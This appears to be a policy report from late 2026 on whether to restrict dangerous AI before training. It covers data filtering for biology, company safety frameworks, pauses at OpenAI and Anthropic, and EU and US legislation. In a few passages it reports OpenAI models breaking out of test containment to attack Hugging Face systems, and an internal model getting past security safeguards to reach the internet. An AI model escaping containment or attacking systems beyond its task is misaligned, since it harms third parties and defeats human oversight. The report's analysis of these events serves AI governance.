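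Filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on related biology text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text, which can accidentally weaken ordinary safeguards, did not bring the dangerous knowledge back. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information from its prompt or a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could find the information without the model.

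*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. A small language model scored each document for harmfulness, and the researchers removed those above a threshold. They then trained pairs of models on the same number of documents, one with the filter and one without. The filter lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous subjects from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over chance. The researchers found no significant loss in general knowledge, ordinary science or programming.

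This is a much smaller effect than in *Deep Ignorance*, and the unfiltered model had little dangerous knowledge to begin with. The Anthropic study is therefore better evidence that filtering can preserve ordinary abilities than that it removes much danger. Chen and colleagues described the model only as medium-sized and left the durability of the effect to later work. In their tests, a larger model was the best at sorting invented examples, but adding it as a second check made the filter slightly worse, apparently because real documents are harder to sort.

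More precise filters may preserve more harmless knowledge. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same reduction in medical knowledge, removing individual tokens preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than removing whole documents. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found that strict filtering of viral proteins became more effective as protein models grew, and that it largely spared performance on other proteins. But filtering is not a durable safeguard for these models, because they also found that later training on the missing kind of data restored the lost performance, as Brixi and colleagues had warned it might.

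It is still uncertain how well filtering would work on a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues admit that their models were weaker than others of the same size, and a much stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from what it knows. By August 2025, several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none had published precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

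Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular fact. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this might remove knowledge of specific methods but leave any tendency to deceive.

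### Proposals to restrict the data

When a developer leaves data out of its model, others can still use them. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers were also making their "best guess" about what to exclude because no expert-backed guidance existed.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in early 2026 by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, proposed a framework for governing biological data. It said that more than 100 researchers had backed an appeal against harmful uses of AI in biology after a conference marking fifty years since Asilomar. Axios reported that the researchers had endorsed the framework itself, which goes further than the paper does.

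A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. The lowest level covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Higher levels add records of who uses the data, then checks on users, then approval of each use. For the most hazardous data, researchers would bring their programs to a secure computing system and take out only results that had passed a safety check. The rules would apply only to new data, because nobody can withdraw data that are already public.

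Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. The rules would also apply to privately funded researchers, whom the American review of pathogen experiments mostly did not cover. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated" in earlier rules as too vague, but use it to define four of their five levels. The board would have to replace it with something more objective.

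In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative also published a plan for tiered access to biological AI tools, rather than data (*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, 2026). In May, Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) recommended managed access to data, partly for economic reasons, because American biological data are scattered across incompatible systems.

### Objections from open science and vaccine research

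Open data let scientists check one another's work and build on it quickly. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, so they want to leave most data unrestricted. They also propose deadlines and appeals for reviews, because scientists have complained that the NIH committees protecting the privacy of genetic data take months and make decisions that seem arbitrary.

Vaccine research is a harder case for the proposal. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by a sympathetic critic at the University of Virginia, applies the proposal to the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and Moderna and BioNTech were using early research to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into the restricted levels.

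Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a serious outbreak. In January 2020, though, a panel that might not yet have met would have had to decide whether to lift them without knowing how far the virus would spread. A rule that opened the data automatically once health authorities reported a new human disease would avoid this delay. But as the critic points out, the security case for restricting data is also strongest at such moments.

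Between outbreaks, secure systems could let vaccine researchers keep working with restricted data. *AI and the Future of Medical Countermeasures to Protect Against Biological Threats* argues for using American national laboratories, which already have powerful computers and handle sensitive data. Existing secure systems for health research show that scientists can work this way, but they don't show that large AI training runs can be done on such systems. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the computing to be expensive and want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

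Some critics question whether anyone knows enough to regulate. When experts called for rules on biological models in 2024, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, said in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) that "we absolutely need to better understand the capability itself" first. Pannu argued in 2026 that because people keep failing to predict what AI will be able to do, it is worth guarding against the worst cases without knowing when they might happen. Her argument is stronger for new data than for existing data, because restrictions can be lifted later, while publication is irreversible.

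The proposal also assumes that a model can gain an ability only from data closely related to it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. If models generalise well enough from ordinary data, the levels will need revising. The scheme would also need other countries to join, since data cross borders easily. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that private or state-held datasets could still leave outsiders unsure what a model can do.

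### Which capabilities a developer can leave out

The ability that Evo 2's developers gave up was close to a separable goal like the mirror bacterium. It depended on data they could identify, and few of the model's users needed it. The table compares it with other abilities that a developer might want to avoid.

| Capability | What it depends on | What leaving it out would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling viruses that infect people | Data on those viruses | Help with vaccines, unless approved researchers get separate access |
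| Recalling facts relevant to weapons | A small share of the training text | Some ordinary biology, if the filter is crude |
| Original scientific reasoning | Skills learned from many subjects | Much of the model's value to scientists |
| Improving AI without human direction | Programming and research skills | Much of what AI companies sell |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge out of a model's weights and put it in a database that the model can access only when a trusted user is using it. This would further reduce the loss to doctors and virologists, but the company would have to decide whom to trust and keep control of the model.

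Filtering training data does not help with general skill, because there is no particular set of documents to remove. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in November 2026, as "highly capable" on biology benchmarks. A filter for known hazards also cannot remove ideas that nobody has written down. OpenAI tests whether its models can invent new methods in computational biology, and explains that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate (quoted in Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026).

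Leaving dangerous capabilities out of specialised models could also become less effective as general-purpose AI improves. In *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), AISI expects AI agents to get better at rebuilding biological tools from published descriptions. A company would give up much more by not building such an agent than by leaving one group of viruses out of a DNA model.

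## AI companies' decisions before training

Companies that train large general-purpose models cannot remove most dangerous abilities by leaving out training data. They mainly test models after training and then decide what to do with them under the rules in their safety frameworks. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also halted or delayed training.

### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. The company periodically tests its models for that ability. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as stronger protection for the model's weights or checks on who may use it. If the company cannot provide them, a good framework commits it to stopping.

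OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber attacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Most companies define their thresholds only in words, but OpenAI set a numerical threshold for AI that improves AI. It is met if the company makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in two months instead of ten, and keeps up that pace for several months.

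These gates come after training because a company needs a model to test, so a halt mostly affects the next model. Testing one model can therefore serve as a pre-development assessment of its successor, but only if the company has promised not to start the successor until the safeguards are ready.

Testing itself can also cause harm. In 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned down to see their full ability. The models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A decision made after testing about what to do with the models would have come too late to prevent this.

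### What twelve frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, and adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies lack many commitments that a competitor has already made.

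Most of the twelve companies had no clear, binding commitment to halt development if safeguards proved insufficient. Four companies shared the top score of 50 per cent on this criterion, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less.

| Company | What it promised | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at critical capability thresholds | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use |
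| Anthropic, before 2026 | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording on models already released |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm |
| xAI | That it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Leaves the choice to xAI |

It is also hard to tell when such a promise should take effect. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But it does not give the probability of such harm OpenAI would accept, and none of the other companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues,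 2026) finds that the safety practices emerging at AI companies often fit poorly with these established methods and may undermine them.

The frameworks did better at describing how a company decides whether to go ahead, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50 per cent on this. Executives usually make the final decision. OpenAI's safety advisory group makes recommendations, but the leadership can decide without it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and the South Korean company Naver leaves the final decision to its board or a risk committee. Few of the others gave their boards a clear role. Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is often unclear who holds a veto.

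Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds to what competitors already offer. Anthropic's policy stated that if another developer had reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". This has some logic, since holding back a model does little good when an equally dangerous one is already available. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But if every company judges only the risk it adds, each addition can look small while the total keeps growing, and one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

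The scores apply to documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. The wording still matters to anyone trying to hold a company to its promises, and some of it has weakened. For example, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several commitments between two versions of its document in 2025.

Anthropic made a larger change in 2026, when version 3 of its policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic, unlike xAI, explained its reasons publicly and at length. The earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards, but the commitment to pause was still one of the few written rules in the industry that could have stopped a training run before it began. Under version 3, any pause by Anthropic alone would depend on what its leaders thought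 at the time.

### The halt at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents, more capable but with no better intentions, could take over much of the internet.

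Amodei thought that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thought later models did give researchers something to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair answer to the knowledge side of the Collingridge dilemma, but it delays the slowdown until the companies have customers, investors and rivals, when slowing down is hardest.

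Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

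OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, though it was reacting to an incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, frontier training now runs without live internet access and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

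On 28 September, during the halt, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and software rewards it for doing well. This usually follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder to predict than an aircraft's. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

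This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, and does so before release. Reinforcement learning is a sensible place for such a check, because a model that attempts tasks can also try to break out of its environment. But the check comes in the middle of development, so it would not stop OpenAI from pre-training a larger model. The guidelines are also initial, and the company expects to revise them. The reviews described in November come later still, when a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release.

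### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after seeing internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

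Whether a doubling is alarming depends on which company's threshold is used. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, though the company later deleted the number. OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 rate. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ, but the same finding could trigger one company's safeguards while falling far short of another's threshold.

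Anthropic announced in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on anything it had observed in current models. A company that acts on forecasts like this can make decisions before training, when it has no model to test.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would extend the delay if its safety and security work had not gone well enough by then. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Anthropic had moved staff to security and monitoring, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security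 issues in its internal systems.

This was the clearest case that autumn of a company holding back before the work that creates a capability. The 18,000 fixes are some evidence that the time was useful, at least for security. They also suggest that much had gone unfixed while Anthropic was training its earlier models.

The same essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes five principles for legislation. One is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon. Companies have used AI for years to filter data and make chips run more efficiently, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would be impractical. He would instead require a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use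 a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period.

Anthropic adopted a shorter version for itself as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait over time, and that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately working on its successor.

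The wait ends after 14 days whether or not the model has passed a test. If staff find something worrying on the tenth day, another rule or decision has to stop them from using the model on the fifteenth. During the wait, Anthropic can still use the new model for other work and continue the same research with its older models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI might advance. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. If the trend is linear, a 90-day wait would gain about six months, half of the shortest period that Amodei hoped for in September. The delays were short because research continued during the wait with the best model already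 in use, which was only slightly behind. These figures depend on one forecasting model of a process nobody has seen, but the reason for the short delays is simple enough that other forecasting models would probably also show a modest delay.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, made a cruder, deliberately generous estimate of 84 days of delay in total. He assumed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would take AI beyond human control, with a 14-day wait for each and no progress during the waits. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), his main objection is that Amodei wants a longer wait but won't adopt it without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

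### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They want the leading companies to agree on two principles. The first would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second would require a company to show that it has sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

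The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. This is a reasonable place to start because most other safeguards depend on monitoring. A company that cannot monitor its models cannot rely on its own tests of them and will have trouble knowing when to stop a training run.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score is better. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest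 approximation of model IQ". Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published OpenAI's scores.

Perplexity tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, so before training a model they can forecast its perplexity better than they can forecast a particular skill such as hacking. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply to a planned model.

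But reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model much more capable at research or hacking without improving its score at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay under the limit and still build something dangerous. Companies would also have to use the same test text and make sure that no model had seen it in training. And the score does not show how a model compares with people, which is what the proposed limits are about.

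Constantin points out that the proposal does not set the first limit. It also names no one to check that companies comply and no consequence for those that don't. It leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

That is a bit harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company has proved its safeguards would still be a limit. But it is accurate about the current proposal, which has no counterpart to SPICE's panel or to the funder that could withhold the money. OpenAI's limits also resemble the airliner's specifications, which the American aviation agency relaxed each time Boeing missed them. OpenAI wants its limits to loosen when safety improves, which is a better reason. But if the company that wants to proceed also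 judges whether safety has improved, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a limit was loosened for that reason or because the company couldn't meet it.

### GPT-6 Cyber, a decision to build

Three and a half weeks before it proposed these limits, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for computer security and deliberately made better at a dangerous skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* explains that the company trained the model to find software flaws and confirm that attackers could use them, while staying within the task a researcher gives it.

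Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system and wrote working attacks for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released fixes.

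OpenAI says it built its cybersecurity model because defenders have a short period to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools, which its October policy paper calls a "defender's window". The Firefox fixes show that the benefit is real, but the same skill also helps attackers. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI therefore gave the model only to a few approved customers at first.

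Much of the danger came from the underlying general model. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*, reported in early September that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month after pausing it for triggering safety protocols. Refusing to make the specialised version would not have removed the ability Astra already had. It is hard to say how much the extra training added, because most of the published comparisons are with older models.

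The known assessments describe a finished model. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability as Critical, one level above its predecessor's High rating, and published a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. Forlini (2026) was already reporting the launch plan in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* on 24 September, in the middle of the training halt. OpenAI may have held an internal review before the training, but it is unclear whether such a review could have led to a decision not to train the model.

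The Critical rating also fits poorly with OpenAI's framework. In the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, OpenAI promised to halt development at critical thresholds. It described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. OpenAI may have settled on adequate safeguards since then, and restricted access is a substantial one. But the Critical threshold now seems to allow a limited release, although it earlier appeared to call for a halt.

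Evo 2's developers had made the opposite choice, but it made their model only slightly less useful, whereas OpenAI would have had to give up the product itself.

### Whether to build, or only when

OpenAI and Anthropic both start from the position that they should build. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei writes that the question has always been how to build AI as well as whether to build it, because careful developers can make the risks very small. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

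The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei mostly asserts this without arguing for it. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz answers that it also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, and that better safety practices do not justify this if even the best ones are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though he thinks this works less well. He offers evidence that competitors copy good practices once job candidates start to mention them, which supports his claim about influence but does not show that the practices are good enough.

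This disagreement explains why the critics find the delays almost worthless and the companies find them burdensome. Six more weeks of careful work is worthwhile if such work can make the risk small, but it does little to reduce the risk if nobody yet knows how to control a much more capable system.

| Decision | Where it falls | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt | During training and testing | 20 September to 1 October |
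| Anthropic's delay | Before pre-training | At least six weeks, longer if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Anthropic's wait | After training, before the model helps with research on more capable models | 14 days, possibly more later |
| OpenAI's proposed thresholds | Before a company passes each capability threshold | Until it shows sufficient safeguards |

The first three are decisions about when to build. OpenAI's thresholds could in principle lead to a decision not to build, because a company that never managed to demonstrate its safeguards could never proceed. For now, the thresholds are not numerical, and no independent body applies them.

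A delay can still end in a decision not to proceed. SPICE's funders first postponed the balloon test, and the team cancelled it eight months later. The supersonic airliner project, by contrast, continued for years as officials responded to each bad review by allowing more time and ordering more studies. One difference was that SPICE had to meet criteria that someone else had written beforehand.

Anthropic has set a condition for ending its delay, but the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. The METR evaluators working inside Anthropic could make that decision more credible by reporting what the company set out to fix and whether it did. Without such a report, if pre-training starts in January, outsiders will have little way of knowing whether Anthropic would have waited longer if the condition had not been met.

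## Laws that would require approval before training

A law could let someone outside the company decide whether a model is trained. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States required developers to get permission before training a general-purpose model. The EU requires notice of very large models, and several American states require developers to publish safety plans. Where a government does have the power to refuse permission, that power usually covers a model's release rather than its training.

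### What the EU bans and what it wants to know

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans practices such as harmful manipulation and scoring people on their social behaviour. Nearly all the bans apply to selling, deploying or using a system, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. EU product-safety law generally works this way, and the act's preamble also states that the law should respect the freedom of science. This approach is adequate for social scoring, which hurts nobody until someone uses it, but it is less suited to a model that thieves could copy, or that could misbehave, before its release.

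The rules for large general-purpose models apply earlier in development. The act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. Because companies reserve computing power well in advance, the Commission's 2025 guidelines call for them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The developer may therefore have to give notice before the model exists, but it does not have to wait for an answer before training. The Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules, or make it restrict or withdraw a model already on the market.

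The Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act, covers more of the development process. Signatories promise to have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and to choose points during development for lighter tests, for example after a certain amount of computing. They also promise to continue developing a model only if they consider its risks acceptable. This is a stage gate during training, but the company sets the criteria and judges whether it has met them. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign.

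### California's retreat from the start of training

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied before training. A developer planning a training run that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million would first have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Even this bill would not have required the state's permission. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

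SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, mainly requires disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large companies must publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents. The state can fine a large company for breaking its own framework, but it cannot block a training run or a release, and the law sets no level of risk at which a company must stop.

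New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may now return to regulating the earlier stage. On 7 December 2026, lawmakers there introduced bills that include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). How much the moratorium would stop depends on how it defines self-improving AI, because companies already use AI for much of their research.

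### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major bills on frontier AI that were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
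|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (July version) | The planned release of an advanced model | The planned use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Power to block | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Yes, because release requires approval | Yes, held by the Commerce Secretary |
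| Reach over training | Emergency orders to suspend it (July version) | The licence covers release only | Limits on how fast capabilities or inputs grow |

The FRONTIER Act would apply to a company once it starts a large training run, but the company would not need permission for the run. This trigger is described in a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, who sponsored the bill and has since revised it.

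The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling training. It would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require a company to set and stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Computing power is an input, so CAISI could in effect limit the size of a planned run. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. A company could start most runs without approval, but a run that exceeded its bounds would be illegal.

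Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. METR estimated that the pace of progress in Anthropic's models had doubled. At that pace, 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to.

The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost immediately. Jacobs, one of the draft's sponsors, describes them in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) as authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such powers are useful against a model that has escaped its test environment, but officials need evidence of danger to use them, and that evidence may not exist before training.

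*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet department for AI. A permanent ban would not require a new decision on whether superintelligence is worth the risk. But somebody would still have to judge whether a planned training run was likely to produce it, so the ban would need either an advance assessment or a wide safety margin.

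### The White House accord

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord sets out four layers of checks, including evaluators from outside the companies and independent oversight by their boards. It mentions future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". OpenAI was already under a stricter rule of its own that day, because its halt to frontier training was still in force.

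The companies in the accord are now to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the reported terms lets the government refuse a training run. The auditors could still make a later approval law easier to administer, because they would learn how each company plans and tests its models.

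In practice the government already has some influence over releases. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes how OpenAI limited a launch in the summer of 2026 to a few partners at the government's request, then released GPT-5.6 widely after the administration reportedly agreed. The think tank treats this as de facto government approval. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from the office of Sen. Schiff, senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and criticised the Commerce Department's use of a rarely invoked power against Anthropic in June. Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace this approach with a system set out in law, but it would still apply at the point of release.

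### From notice to permission

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has proposed moving the decision to the start of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions for governing frontier AI. The first is national regulation that tightens as models become more capable.

At first, a company would only have to notify the government of a planned training run above a computing threshold, which Belfield puts at 10²⁶ operations. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment covering the abilities it expected, its security and its plans for testing. The assessment might take the form of a safety case, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually the company would need the regulator's approval to start the run, and to get it would have to show that the risks were low enough. It would need separate approval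 to release the model.

Audits of data centres would help catch companies that trained without giving notice. In one method, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a late reply suggests that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. Governments could also allow only companies that accept oversight to assemble the huge numbers of chips that frontier training needs. This would give the regulator leverage over developers, similar to the leverage that SPICE's funders had through grant money.

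The gradual start has an advantage that Belfield does not stress: officials could compare the abilities that companies forecast with those of the finished models, and learn how far to trust such forecasts before they had to refuse a run. The drawback is time, since Belfield expected his full set of institutions to take years or decades. American regulators would have to begin again at the first step, because in January 2025 Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that had required companies to report planned runs above 10²⁶ operations.

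### Reactors, rockets and drugs

Belfield supports the proposal with comparisons to nuclear power plants and rocket launches, among others. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of how the United States could restrict dangerous AI, adds a comparison to drug trials.

Nuclear licensing most resembles approval before training in its timing. The traditional American procedure requires one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it, so the regulator can refuse before construction starts. However, engineers can calculate from a reactor's design how it will behave if a pump fails, while there is no similar way to calculate from a training plan whether a model will be able to hack a bank.

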